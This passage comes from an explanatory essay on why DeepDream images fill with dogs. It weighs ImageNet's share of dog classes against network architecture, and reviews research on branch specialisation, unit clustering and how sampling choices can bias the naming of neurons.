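Some of the dogs' prominence also comes from the user's choice of layer. GoogLeNet has nine main blocks of layers, and the notebook uses the fifth by default. Earlier blocks mostly produce edges and textures. Kogan (2015), in *Deepdream prototypes*, found that amplifying part of the first block brought out subjects he had seldom seen, such as bowls resembling chalices, though these may have been simple curves that happened to look like bowls. Even so, the observation that household objects seldom appear is based on the layers people usually chose.

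The starting photograph matters because the algorithm amplifies whatever is already active. In the examples by Mordvintsev and colleagues, horizons tended to fill with towers and pagodas, rocks and trees turned into buildings, and leaves turned into birds and insects. *Deep Convolutional Networks as Models of Generalization and Blending Within Visual Creativity* adds that patterns first grow where the image already contains something like them, but that with enough steps every region turns into something that strongly activates the layer. Many people ran DeepDream on portraits and pets, whose eyes and noses easily turn into a dog's face. This can't fully explain the dogs, though, because they also appeared in pictures of clouds and a college dormitory.

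The objective itself can favor some features over others, because squaring the activations lets a few strong units outweigh many weak ones. Suppose a layer has ten units that respond to parts of dogs and can reach an activation of 30, and ninety others that can reach only 10. The ten dog units can add 10 × 30², or 9,000, to the sum of squares, as much as the other ninety combined. They have a further advantage if a single dog's head activates all ten, while the others need ninety different objects. A picture could then fill with dogs even though only a tenth of the units respond to them.

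According to the notebook, some patterns appear more often than others, and these are like "basins of attraction", states towards which a process drifts from many starting points. To get different patterns, the user can supply a second image as a guide, such as a photograph of flowers, and the program raises the activations that best match the guide instead of the strongest ones. This changes the style of the output without retraining. Klingemann avoided the dogs by switching off selected activations, which gave him unusual textures. Mordvintsev later told Bailey that the same network can produce a "beautiful universe of patterns" if the user is more selective.

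DeepDream's default output is a poor guide to how much of a network responds to dogs. Google's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) similarly distinguishes DeepDream, which showed what was "interesting to the network", from later work that showed what individual neurons do.

### What the match can support

The count makes it plausible that ImageNet's dogs caused DeepDream's dogs, and the places networks make it likely. But the match is looser than the 12% figure suggests, because that figure describes only the training set, and the commentators did not count how much of a typical DeepDream picture shows dogs. People also chose which pictures to share, and *Why DeepDream Dreams of Doggies* describes the dogs as more evocative than the cars and buildings.

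Frequency, granularity and likeness all predict that dogs will be prominent, so even a better count of the pictures would not show which property was responsible. Separating them would require a training set in which one property varies without the others.

*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014) shows that this is practical, although it had a different purpose. It added a 1,001st class to ImageNet-1k, made up of images that a network had confidently labelled but people could not recognise. The new class had 9,000 training images, about seven times as many as an ordinary class. A single class of 9,000 dogs, in a training set with no other dogs, would likewise make dogs common without dividing them into breeds. If DeepDream produced dogs far more often with this class than with a dog class of ordinary size, frequency would have an effect that breed labels could not explain.

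## Groups of units observed in trained networks

Researchers have examined units and the weights between them to learn whether the units behind DeepDream's pictures form groups, which the pictures do not show. Their studies bear on two claims. The first is that groups exist, meaning that units of a similar kind sit in the same part of a layer or connect mainly to one another. One trained network can be enough to establish this. The second is that the architecture determines what a group responds to, whatever images the network learned from. Testing this takes at least two networks with the same architecture and different training images.

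### Specialised branches in InceptionV1

InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, has nine blocks, which researchers call mixed3a, mixed3b, mixed4a to mixed4e, mixed5a and mixed5b. Each block splits into four branches and then joins their activations into one list. The branches differ in filter size, with the largest filters in the 5x5 branch.

Voss, Goh and colleagues (2021) found in *Branch Specialization* that units of the same type often share a branch. In mixed3a, all nine units that distinguish black-and-white from colour are in the 5x5 branch. In mixed3b, the 5x5 branch contains all 30 units that respond to curves, circles, spirals and related shapes. It also contains a disproportionate number of eye and fur detectors, many of which use some of the same components as the curve detectors. These shared components, rather than the number of dogs in the training set, may be why eye and fur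 detectors end up together.

Voss and colleagues suggest that a feedback loop during training produces these groups. Suppose the first layer of one branch happens to detect slightly more colours than the first layers of the other branches. The second layer in that branch can then build colour detectors more easily than shape detectors, so training adds more of them. Those detectors make colour more useful in the first layer. The loop depends on the branches being separate, because otherwise the second layer could take colour information from any branch.

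Filter size complicates this explanation, since a larger filter may suit curves better. Voss and colleagues reply that mixed3a and mixed3b are neighbours with fairly similar features, yet the 5x5 branch specialises in colour in one layer and in curves in the other. Filter size alone would predict the same specialism in both. The reply is reasonable, but it rests on two branches of one network.

### How unlikely the grouping is

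The 5x5 branch of mixed3a has 32 of the block's 256 units. If the nine black-and-white against colour units had landed in the block at random, about one of them would be in that branch. The first has a 32/256 chance of landing there. Given that it does, the second has a 31/255 chance, and so on down to 24/248 for the ninth:

(32 × 31 × … × 24) / (256 × 255 × … × 248) ≈ 2.5 × 10⁻⁹

That is about 2.5 in a billion, below the bound of one in 10⁸ that Voss and colleagues give. The same calculation gives about 1.7 × 10⁻²³ for the curve units, all 30 of which are in a branch with 96 of the 480 units.

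The researchers may have noticed the pattern before calculating its probability, in which case the calculation should account for other patterns they could have noticed. If someone could have looked for 50 types of unit in each of InceptionV1's 36 branches, there were 1,800 opportunities for a coincidence. Multiplying the first probability by 1,800 raises it only to about 4.5 in a million. The researchers also sorted the units by hand and could have missed some. If three more units of the same type were outside the branch, the chance of finding at least nine of the twelve inside it would still be about 4 in 10 million.

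Random placement is therefore not a plausible explanation. But the calculation uses only the number of units of one type, the size of the branch and the size of the block. If a copy of InceptionV1 trained on photographs of buildings had nine window detectors in the same branch, the probability would be the same. A tiny probability shows that something sorted the units by type, but it does not explain why the type was colour, windows or dogs.

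### Black-and-white against colour under Places365

Voss and colleagues compare training sets for one kind of group, which first appeared in AlexNet. AlexNet's designers split its early layers into two branches to train it on two graphics processors. In the first layer, one branch developed black-and-white edge detectors and the other detectors for broad areas of colour. Voss and colleagues report that the same division appears when AlexNet is retrained and when the first few layers of other designs are split in two. It also appears when those split networks are trained on Places, a collection of scene photographs, instead of ImageNet.

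They then looked for the division in InceptionV1, whose first two convolutional layers have no branches. They applied singular value decomposition to the absolute values of the weights between these layers to find the main patterns in which units connect to which. The strongest pattern separated colour units from black-and-white units, and the second seemed to separate fine detail from coarse. The strongest pattern was also colour against black-and-white in a copy of InceptionV1 trained on Places365, a version of Places with 365 kinds of scene.

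This led to a prediction that a layer with more than two branches would divide by fineness of detail as well as by colour. Voss and colleagues built a small ImageNet network with four branches in its first layer. One branch specialised in fine black-and-white detail, another in medium, mostly black-and-white detail, a third in medium colour detail, and the last in coarse colour. This division also develops without branches, so the branches seem to make its location visible.

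The Places comparison is good evidence that ImageNet's choice of subjects, including dogs, does not cause the colour division. The division could still depend on other features of the training data. ImageNet and Places both consist largely of ordinary colour photographs, and a network trained only on grey images would have no colour to separate. Training on ordinary colour photographs may be enough to produce colour units, edge units and a division between them.

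The comparison provides little evidence about dog units, because it covers only the first layers, which detect colours and edges rather than animals. For later layers, Voss and colleagues say that branches specialising in curves seem quite common, but they had examined only mixed3b carefully. They report no Places test for mixed3b's eye and fur detectors. *Analysis of Branch Specialization and its Application in Image Decomposition* (2022) lists further reports of specialised branches in various designs and tasks. These reports make it more likely that branches specialise in general, but they do not show what determines the subject of any one branch.

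### Animal features in the 5x5 branches

Many units in InceptionV1's later blocks respond to several unrelated things, so sorting them by hand no longer works well. In *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, Bozoukov (2025) therefore sorted features instead of units, from mixed4a to mixed4e.

Bozoukov first ran ImageNet photographs through the network. A convolutional layer produces a separate list of activations for each position on a grid over the image, and in these blocks the grid is 14 by 14 for a photograph of standard size. From each photograph, Bozoukov kept the ten positions whose lists had the largest norm (their length as vectors). A sparse autoencoder then learned to reconstruct these lists from a dictionary with 16 times as many features as the block has units, so a block of 500 units would get 8,000 features. For each list, a "top-k" rule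 kept the 32 most active features and set the others to zero. Bozoukov trained each autoencoder on about a billion lists.

Because the autoencoder covered all four branches at once, Bozoukov could calculate how much of each feature lay in each branch. In mixed4a, the 5x5 branch had features for complex geometric shapes, as Voss and colleagues had proposed. In the next four blocks, the branch had mainly animal features. Those in mixed4b responded to animals in particular positions or poses, such as facing left. Mixed4c had both pose and general animal features, and mixed4d and mixed4e had features for particular kinds of animal, including dogs. Colour features in mixed4d lay largely in the 1x1 branch.

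Bozoukov also traced a path through three blocks. Features for animals facing left and right in mixed4b fed a feature for animal faces in mixed4c, which fed three features in mixed4d, one for fluffy white dog fur and two for dog legs. The 5x5 branch of each feature's block contributed most to that feature.

Keeping only ten positions per photograph limits how much strongly activating photographs can skew the data, but it may underrepresent backgrounds. If the photographs came from ImageNet-1k, dog photographs supplied about 12% of the positions, however strongly they activated the network. Within each photograph, the method keeps the positions that activate the block most. Bozoukov chose it to save computation, reasoning that most positions show background. A photograph of a small dog in a meadow may contribute ten positions from the dog and none from the grass. The dictionary would then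 contain fewer features for grass, sky or brick than the network could support.

DeepDream raises the same quantity, summed over the whole layer, and its default layer is the fifth block, mixed4c. If dogs' heads produce unusually large activations there, both methods will bring them out. Bozoukov's animal features are therefore not fully independent confirmation of what the DeepDream pictures seemed to show. Large activations may also have extra influence on the autoencoder, because the same percentage error adds four times as much to the squared error when the activations are twice as large.

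In mixed4d, the share of each animal feature that lies in the 5x5 branch is mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. The branch has 64 of the block's 528 units, so a feature pointing in a random direction would have about 12% of its squared length there, but about 35% of its length, since the square root of 0.12 is 0.35. A share of 0.4 would therefore be a strong concentration if it is a share of squared length, but barely above chance if it is a share of length. Bozoukov describes the share as a part of the feature's norm but gives no formula, so the lower values are hard to interpret.

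Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, used a sparse autoencoder on all the branches of the layer mixed3b. The share of each feature that lay in the 5x5 branch ranged from almost nothing to 80%, with curve detectors among the highest. Gorton concluded that many features are best understood as spread over several branches. "The dog branch" would therefore be a misleading name even if animal features are more concentrated in one branch.

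The feedback loop doesn't readily explain why animal features favour the 5x5 branch in four consecutive blocks, because the branches rejoin at the end of each block and every branch in the next block receives the activations of all four branches. The 5x5 branches do share a filter size, and a large filter may help detect arrangements as broad as an animal's pose. If so, the architecture influences the kind of pattern a branch detects, and the training images influence which objects show that pattern.

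Bozoukov did not test whether dataset bias explains what the clusters encode. The study gives examples of features rather than a full classification, and it covers only a network trained on ImageNet. The autoencoders were also trained on ImageNet photographs, and the example images used to name the features came from ImageNet too. The large share of dogs in ImageNet could therefore have affected the network, the features the autoencoders learned, and the names given to those features.

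### Finding groups without branches

Most vision networks do not have branches like InceptionV1's. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) looked for groups in such networks by treating each network as a graph, with units as points and lines joining units in neighbouring layers. The strength of a line is the absolute value of the weight between the two units. For convolutional channels, it is the sum of the absolute values in the filter that connects them.

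A good division into groups has strong lines within groups and weak lines between them. The normalised cut, or n-cut, measures this. Each group has a fraction, which is the total strength of the lines leaving the group divided by the total strength of the lines attached to its units, counting a line twice if both ends are inside. The n-cut is the sum of these fractions, so a low value means the groups are well separated.

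Suppose units A and B feed units C and D. The connections A–C and B–D have strength 9, and A–D and B–C have strength 1. Each unit's connections add up to 10, so the total for any group of two units is 20. If A and C form one group and B and D the other, the connections between the groups have a total strength of 2, and the n-cut is 2/20 + 2/20 = 0.2. If A is grouped with D and B with C, that total is 18, and the n-cut is 18/20 + 18/20 = 1.8.

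Checking every possible division of a large network is impractical, so spectral clustering finds an approximate answer. It first turns the graph into a matrix, the normalised Laplacian, which combines the strength of each connection with the total strength at each unit. It then calculates the matrix's first k eigenvectors, where k is the number of groups wanted. These give each unit k coordinates, which tend to be similar for units that are strongly connected to each other. Finally, it runs k-means on the coordinates to group the units. The method uses no photographs, so skew in the analysis set does not affect it.

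Some ways of dividing even a random network into groups look better than others, so Filan and colleagues shuffled the weights within each layer, repeated the clustering and compared the n-cuts. They divided each ImageNet network into 12 groups and compared it with 100 shuffled versions. The n-cut divided by 12 is roughly the average share of a group's connection strength that links it to other groups.

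| Network | n-cut | n-cut after shuffling | Connection strength leaving a group | The same after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 7.80 | 8.21 | 65% | 68% |
| ResNet-18 | 7.90 | 8.51 | 66% | 71% |
| ResNet-50 | 4.13 | 4.19 | 34% | 35% |
| Inception-V3 | 2.91 | 2.94 | 24.2% | 24.5% |

Each of these networks was more clusterable than at least 99 of its 100 shuffled versions, so training had made the groups more distinct than the sizes of the weights alone would. But in VGG-16 and ResNet-18, about two thirds of a typical group's connection strength still led outside the group. Inception-V3, a later, branched relative of InceptionV1, had much better-separated groups, but it kept almost all of that advantage after shuffling, so most of the separation came from its wiring rather than from anything it had learned.

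### Groups without any subject matter

Filan and colleagues also trained small networks on images of random pixels with random labels. With 60,000 such images, the networks could not learn the labels, and their n-cuts stayed between about 10.2 and 10.3, the same as before training. With only 3,000 images, networks without dropout (a technique that switches off random units during training) memorised all the labels. After the researchers removed 90% of the weights, these networks had an average n-cut of 8.7, against 9.2 for shuffled versions. They were about as clusterable as networks trained on handwritten digits or pictures of clothing.

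Groups of units can form even when the training images contain no objects. Learning seems to be necessary, since networks that failed to learn did not become more clusterable, but the images do not need a recurring subject such as dogs. The existence of a group therefore does not show that the data contains a matching category.

Filan and colleagues also trained networks on a mixture of handwritten digits and images of vertical lines. If groups formed because different parts of a network handle different kinds of image, these networks should have been more clusterable than networks trained on either kind alone. Instead, their n-cuts fell between the two. Without dropout, the averages were 8.9 for digits, 7.4 for lines and 8.0 for a mixture in which every label covered both kinds. The researchers warn that the result may not carry over to photographs because the line images are artificial.

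The task did affect clustering when it had separable parts. Some networks saw two digits side by side and had to give the last digit of their sum, which requires reading each digit before combining the two. Others saw two examples of the same digit and had to name it. The networks that added were more clusterable, relative to shuffled versions, than those that named the digit. Training data can thus affect how strongly units group together as well as what they respond to, but the effect here came from the structure of the problem rather than how common a subject was.

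### Testing what the groups do

Units can be strongly connected without sharing a recognisable function. Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, therefore tested what groups of units do. They grouped units either by weights or by how closely their activations correlated over a set of images. They used 32 clusters for ImageNet networks and examined each cluster's units one layer at a time.

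A group counts as important if accuracy falls when the researchers switch it off. It counts as coherent if its units appear to respond to related things, which Hod and colleagues measured in three ways. First, they switched off the group and checked whether accuracy fell much more for some classes than for others. For the other two measures, they computed an image to activate the whole group as strongly as possible. A high total activation suggests that the units respond to features that can appear together. If the network also labels that image confidently, the group may be specific to a class.

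Hod and colleagues compared each group with 19 controls, each a random set of the same number of units from the same layer. They matched size and layer because switching off 50 units usually does more harm than switching off five, and some layers matter more than others. They ranked each group against its controls and combined the ranks into a score, the average of −ln(p), where p is the group's percentile and a low p means a better result than the controls. Groups no better than random ones would score about 0.98.

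In VGG-16, the importance scores ranged from 1.66 to 2.54, depending on how the researchers formed the groups. Switching off a group also had a larger average effect than switching off a random group, by up to about 50%. In ResNet-18, the scores ranged from 1.29 to 1.42. A few of its groups were unusually important, but switching off a typical group did no more harm than switching off a random one.

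In coherence tests on VGG-16 and the similar VGG-19, one computed image activated a group about 10% to 20% more strongly than it would a random group, so the units seemed to respond to related features. But the two tests based on class labels found almost no evidence of coherence. In VGG-16, switching off a group had more uniform effects across classes than switching off random units. Hod and colleagues concluded that the groups perform coherent tasks that are not specific to a class.

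This counts against the simple view that each group of connected units recognises one category, but it does not rule out a group for dogs in general. An image that excites such a group might lead the network to divide its probability among many breeds, which the confidence test would treat as a lack of specialisation. The test of accuracy by class should detect whether all the dog classes lost accuracy and others did not, but it uses only the most and least affected of the 1,000 classes. With 50 validation photographs per class, one photograph changes a class's accuracy by two percentage points, so chance can have a large effect on the extremes. Comparing the average loss of accuracy across all 118 breeds with the loss in other classes would be a more sensitive test for dogs.

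The random groups control for size and layer but not for training data. A group that responds to dogs and one that responds to buildings could be equally important and coherent. Hod and colleagues tested networks trained on several datasets, but the networks also differed in design, and they did not set out to compare what the groups in each network responded to.

Near-copies of the same unit are also a problem, because their similar weights and activations would make them look coherent even if they did nothing very interesting together. Hod and colleagues thought copies were not the whole explanation. Grouping by activations should pick up copies more readily than grouping by weights, but it did not give reliably better results. Dropout encourages copying, but they also found important groups in networks trained without it.

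### Different measures, different groups

Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, found that dropout made units more clusterable mainly by turning them into near-copies of one another. Their larger finding was that which units belong together depends on how one defines similarity.

One study trained more than 300 networks on handwritten digits and used eight measures of similarity between their units. Four "upstream" measures were based on how units respond to the input, for instance whether they are active for the same images, and four "downstream" measures were based on how units affect the output or the loss. For each measure, an algorithm searched for the division of units with the highest modularity, which is the total similarity within groups minus the amount expected by chance. The upstream measures mostly produced similar groups, as did the downstream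 measures, but there was little overlap between the upstream and downstream groups.

Two units might both respond to muzzles, for example, while one helps to separate dogs from cats and the other terriers from hounds. An upstream measure would group them, but a downstream measure might not. A group of units that respond to dogs is therefore not necessarily one the network uses to recognise dogs. Training did bring the two families of measures slightly closer together. Digits are much simpler than photographs, and Lange and colleagues say the two families may agree better in larger networks with more structured tasks.

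The analysis also covered 100 untrained networks of each design. Agreement among the upstream measures appeared only after training, but much of the agreement among the downstream measures was present before it. Some groups can therefore come from the wiring and the random starting weights, without any training on images.

In *Modularity in Transformers*, Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman (2024) found something similar in a vision transformer, a newer kind of network that divides an image into patches and exchanges information between them. For each of the 20 broad categories in CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, they selected the units whose activity was most specific to that category, about an eighth of the total on average. Removing the units for one category often worsened the network's performance on related ones. Performance fell together for fish, aquatic mammals and reptiles,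 and also for insects and other invertebrates.

The researchers made the same selection in a transformer with random weights, and the overall pattern of overlap between categories was quite similar to the trained network's. Since the random network had learned nothing, the frequency of categories in training data cannot explain the pattern. A likelier cause is that photographs of fish and aquatic mammals both contain a lot of blue water, so they produce similar activations even through random weights. Training did increase some overlaps, such as the one between the two vehicle categories, which was small in the random network and much larger in the trained one.

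Pochinkov and colleagues also clustered the units by their input weights. The units for a category fell into fewer clusters in the trained network than in the random one, especially in early layers. The analysis used CIFAR-100, which has the same number of photographs in every category, so the analysis images did not introduce ImageNet's skew. But the study compared only one trained network with one random network, so it cannot separate the effect of training in general from the effect of particular training images.

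### Where a group's subject comes from

In *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) are more sceptical about the groups in ordinary networks, which they call "highly enmeshed". They measured the share of a layer's squared weights that stays within matching groups of input and output units. When they divided a network trained on CIFAR-10 into two groups, the share was about 0.6, compared with 0.5 for a random division. This is consistent with the results of Filan and colleagues, because groups can be more distinct than chance would produce and still have too many connections between them for anyone to study each separately.

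A network's functions can be separable even when its units don't form clear groups. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) studied subspaces, which are sets of directions in the space of activations, each of which can involve many units. In vision models, removing one subspace affected content and removing another affected style, even though the two subspaces involved overlapping sets of units. A network could likewise process dogs in a separate subspace without having a group of dog units for spectral clustering to find.

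Golechha and colleagues then changed the training so that clear groups would form. They divided the units into equal groups in advance and rewarded the network for keeping its weights within them. In a network with four groups trained on CIFAR-10, individual groups specialised in particular labels. One group could identify deer when the researchers switched off the other three, and the network largely lost that ability without it. They found the same pattern for trucks with another group.

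In this experiment, the reward for separation explains why the network had distinct groups. It can't explain why one of them recognised deer, because the four groups started with the same design and the reward did not use labels. The label "deer" came from the training data, and the random starting weights probably determined which group came to recognise deer. CIFAR-10 has the same number of photographs of each class, so deer did not get a group by being more common than the other classes.

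InceptionV1's branches are less interchangeable because their filters differ in size, and features for poses or complex shapes may be more likely to form in the 5x5 branch as a result. Repeating Bozoukov's analysis on a copy of InceptionV1 trained on Places365, with the same photographs for both networks, could test how far the design influences the features. Finding animal features in the same branches of the Places365 network would suggest that the architecture determines what the features represent. Finding features for buildings or furniture there instead would suggest that it determines only which branch they form in.

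## What sampled images reveal and what they distort

After running Bozoukov's analysis on two networks, someone would still have to decide what each feature responds to. The calculations produce lists of units, features or photographs, and an analyst names them by looking at a sample of photographs. That sample may show only part of what the group responds to, and it also reflects the proportions of the collection it came from.

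### Choosing which photographs to look at

Analysts studying a single unit most often look at the photographs that activate it most strongly, usually between nine and a hundred of them. For a cluster of images, they look at the photographs closest to its centre. They can instead draw at random from the whole cluster or, for a single unit, from every photograph that activates it above a set level. A compromise is to sort the photographs by activation, divide the ranking into bands and draw a few from each.

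The images that activate a unit most strongly tend to show a pattern at its clearest. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) compares automatic explanations written from five of a unit's top 20 samples with explanations written from five random samples, scoring each on how well it predicts the unit's activations. For units that respond to images, explanations from top samples scored 0.160 and those from random samples scored 0.140. But the test used other samples from the same top 20, which favours explanations written from top samples. The random samples came from the full collection of 23,000, so many may not have activated the unit at all.

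The images that activate a unit most also account for very little of what it does. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) switched off the units of ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier, one at a time and measured the effect on each validation photograph. On average, the 15 photographs that activated a unit most accounted for 0.258% of its total effect, and the top tenth of photographs accounted for 31%. Fifteen photographs are 0.03% of the validation set, so the unit's effect on each was about nine times its effect on an average photograph, but 15 are too few to describe the unit.

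Unit 136 in the last block of that network responds strongly to snow and skiing and more weakly to dog-like animals. A reader who saw only its top images would miss the animals, so this way of sampling can hide responses to dogs as well as exaggerate them.

*CLIP-Dissect* (2022), which introduces a method for labelling units automatically, reports that the labels fit a unit's top 0.1% of images well, but that the top 1% and 5% show quite different subjects. Labels for colours and other simple properties still fit these wider ranges better than labels for objects did. Part of the reason is that most collections contain few images of any one object. In the ImageNet validation set, the top 0.1% is 50 photographs, the size of one class, and the top 5% is 2,500. Even a perfect teapot detector would have only 50 teapots among its top 2,500 images. The set has 5,900 photographs of dogs, enough to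 fill the entire top 5%, so a dog unit will look more consistent than an equally selective teapot unit.

La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, divide a unit's non-zero activations into several ranges and search for the combination of labelled concepts that best fits each one. Earlier methods of this kind used only the top 0.5% of activations, and moving that threshold changed the kinds of labels that units received. A name such as "dog unit" should therefore come with the range of activations it covers.

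A unit's top images also cannot show how many photographs of a class, such as dogs, fail to activate it. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) examined an earlier definition in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, under which a unit is an object detector if more than 75% of its 60 top images show the same thing. They compared this with the unit's hit rate, the share of a class's photographs that activate it above a threshold, and its false-alarm rate, the share of all other photographs that do. The units that looked most selective had low hit rates, high false-alarm rates or both. The main analysis used 721,536 photographs that AlexNet had classified correctly, about 720 per class, so 60 photographs could cover only about 8% of an average class.

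Looking beyond the top images need not be expensive. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) uses importance sampling, which draws the more informative images more often, then gives them less weight so that the result still describes the whole collection. This cut the cost of human labelling about 30-fold. Combined with other savings, it cut the estimated cost of a large study from $108,000 to $720.

### How many dogs are too many?

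Suppose an analyst draws 20 photographs at random from a cluster and finds dogs in four of them. If the base rate for dogs is 12%, the enrichment is 0.20/0.12, or 1.7.

The binomial test gives the probability of finding at least k dogs among n photographs if the cluster has nothing to do with dogs and the base rate is p:

P(X ≥ k) = Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to i = n

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i photographs out of n. The last column below shows how many of 1,000 unrelated clusters would reach each count by chance.

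| Dogs in 20 photographs | Enrichment | Probability of at least this many | Expected among 1,000 unrelated clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.7 | 21% | 213 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 2.6% | 26 |
| 7 | 2.9 | 0.67% | 7 |
| 9 | 3.8 | 0.025% | 0.25 |
| 10 | 4.2 | 0.0036% | 0.04 |

Four dogs among a cluster's sampled images are not evidence that the cluster encodes dogs. Nine are hard to attribute to chance if the analyst chose the cluster in advance, but an analyst who searched 1,000 clusters for dogs would need at least ten.

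Even a convincing count leaves the size of the enrichment uncertain. If 9 of 20 sampled photographs show dogs, the 95% confidence interval for the share of dog photographs in the whole cluster is 23% to 68%, which puts the enrichment between 1.9 and 5.7.

Enrichment also cannot exceed 1 divided by the base rate. The maximum is 8.3 for dogs at 12%, but 200 for a subject at 0.5%, such as domestic cats in ImageNet-1k. At least two cats would appear in 20 random photographs only 0.45% of the time, so two cats are stronger evidence of a connection with cats than seven dogs are of one with dogs, though few people looking at the photographs would see it that way.

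The binomial test assumes a random sample, so it does not apply to a cluster's top-activating photographs. Near-duplicates also undermine it because they are not independent. A low probability rules out only chance, and the cluster might still be responding to shaggy texture rather than to dogs.

### A pet cluster that looks like a dog cluster

A cluster containing every dog and domestic cat in the ImageNet-1k validation set, and nothing else, would be 96% dogs. The set has 50 photographs per class. By the count used for the base rate, it has 118 dog classes, so the cluster would hold 5,900 photographs of dogs. It has five domestic cat classes, which would add 250 photographs. The eight cat classes mentioned earlier come from a different grouping.

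An analyst who draws nine photographs at random from the cluster will see no cats 69% of the time. With 20 photographs the probability is still 44%, and it falls below 5% only at 73. Most people would call this a dog cluster, although a dog photograph and a cat photograph are equally likely to be included in it.

The cluster is equally enriched for dogs and cats. Dogs make up 96% of the cluster and 11.8% of the collection, a ratio of 8.1. Cats make up 4.1% of the cluster and 0.5% of the collection, also a ratio of 8.1. The table compares this cluster with one that contains 80% of the dogs but only 20% of the cats.

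| Cluster | Dogs | Cats | Dogs' share | Enrichment for dogs | Enrichment for cats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All dogs and all cats | 5,900 | 250 | 96% | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | 4,720 | 50 | 99% | 8.4 | 2.1 |

Dogs make up nearly the same share of the images in both clusters, but they are not enriched in one cluster and are enriched four to one in the other.

Reweighting the classes has the same effect. If each cat photograph counts 23.6 times (118 divided by 5), dogs and cats each make up half of the first cluster, and "pets" becomes the obvious name for it, even though the network has not changed.

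Some more careful statistics still lead to the wrong name. Gale and colleagues also used informedness, the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. For the label "dog", the first cluster has a hit rate of 100% and a false-alarm rate of 0.6%, since it includes 250 of the 44,100 photographs without a dog label. Its informedness is therefore 0.994. For "cat", informedness is only 0.881, because 5,900 dogs count as false alarms. An analyst who chose the label with the higher score would pick "dog" only because the collection has more dogs.

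Looking at the top images makes the distortion worse. Suppose a unit's activations have the same bell-shaped distribution for dogs and for cats. The highest activation among 5,900 dog images will typically be about 0.9 standard deviations above the highest among 250 cat images, because there are more dog images.

If the average activation is half a standard deviation higher for dogs than for cats, a dog photograph is nearly six times as likely as a cat photograph to exceed a level three standard deviations above the dogs' average. Even with equal numbers of dog and cat photographs, images sampled above that level would make a slight preference for dogs look almost exclusive.

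### One network, two collections

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) explained the same network, a scene classifier trained on Places365, using photographs from two different collections with labelled objects, ADE20k and Pascal. Dogs appear in 12.0% of the Pascal images, about the same as their share of ImageNet's classes, but in only 0.5% of the ADE20k images.

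For each kind of scene, the researchers fitted a weighted list of objects that best predicted the network's answer. "Dog" was among the five most heavily weighted objects for cornfields with Pascal, but it was not among the top objects with ADE20k.

Network Dissection gives a unit the label whose outlined image regions best overlap with the places where the unit is most active. When it was applied to 123 units with two image collections, ADE20k and Pascal, 60 of the units received very different labels from the two. For example, unit 239 was labelled "pool-table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. Some units might respond to both objects, but a unit's overlap with the other collection's label was usually below the method's threshold for a detector.

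Another method finds a direction in activation space for each concept. For 32 concepts, the directions from the two collections were nearly perpendicular on average, although each direction separated its own photographs well. Many different directions can separate the same photographs in a space with hundreds of dimensions, which makes this result less concerning.

Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that differences in base rates explain some of these results, but the two collections also differ in what they depict and which objects they label. They fitted the explanations on 60% of each collection, which gave them about 730 dog photographs from Pascal and 60 from ADE20k. The ADE20k explanation may therefore have omitted dogs for lack of examples. The researchers applied these methods to only one network. Their experiment shows that changing the collection can change a unit's name, but not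 how much of the change comes from base rates.

They recommend choosing photographs that resemble the training set. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) likewise recommend taking photographs from the distribution the analyst is interested in. An activation atlas is a map of what a layer represents. To make one for InceptionV1, Carter and colleagues took the activations at one random position in each of a million ImageNet training photographs and arranged them on a plane, with similar ones close together. They then divided the plane into a grid and computed an image for the average activations in each cell.

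The atlas of mixed4c has animal heads in one corner, with fur and legs below them. Carter and colleagues acknowledge that an atlas can only show activations that occur in the sampled photographs. They also drew cells larger if they contained more activations, so the atlas shows ImageNet's proportions as well as the network's categories.

The atlas also has many variations of people, who are common in ImageNet's photographs despite having few classes of their own. Dogs could likewise appear in photographs with other labels, so their true share may be above 12%.

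Photographs that resemble the training set are good for learning how a network handles its usual input. But for an ImageNet network, they repeat the training set's skew towards dogs. To find out whether a cluster is specific to dogs, an analyst also needs images with a different mix of subjects.

### A different meaning in every collection

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, recommend testing any interpretation on several datasets. Their evidence comes from a language model, so it applies to images only by analogy. They ran four text datasets through BERT and examined the ten sentences in each that activated each unit most. For unit 221, the top sentences from a set of online questions included several about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from one set of Wikipedia passages described events on particular dates, and those from a set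 of novels described characters taking out objects.

Annotators who did not know whether they were looking at top sentences or random ones found a shared pattern in 80% of the top-sentence sets for units and 14% of the sets of random sentences. But they also found one in 82% of the top-sentence sets for random directions, which mix the units in arbitrary proportions, so a clear pattern among top examples is poor evidence that a unit has a special role. The average unit had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

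Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this mainly to how sentences are arranged in activation space. Sentences from each dataset occupy a different region, with similar sentences close together. The sentences furthest along any direction are often close together, so they share a subject whether or not the direction represents it. The same could happen with photographs, and in ImageNet the shared subject would often be dogs.

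Some patterns did appear in all four collections. The researchers looked for words that became steadily more or less common as a unit's activation rose. In any single collection, 23% to 30% of unit-word pairs showed such a trend. Only 1.9% showed one in all four, but that is far more than chance would produce.

### Would similar photographs cluster anyway?

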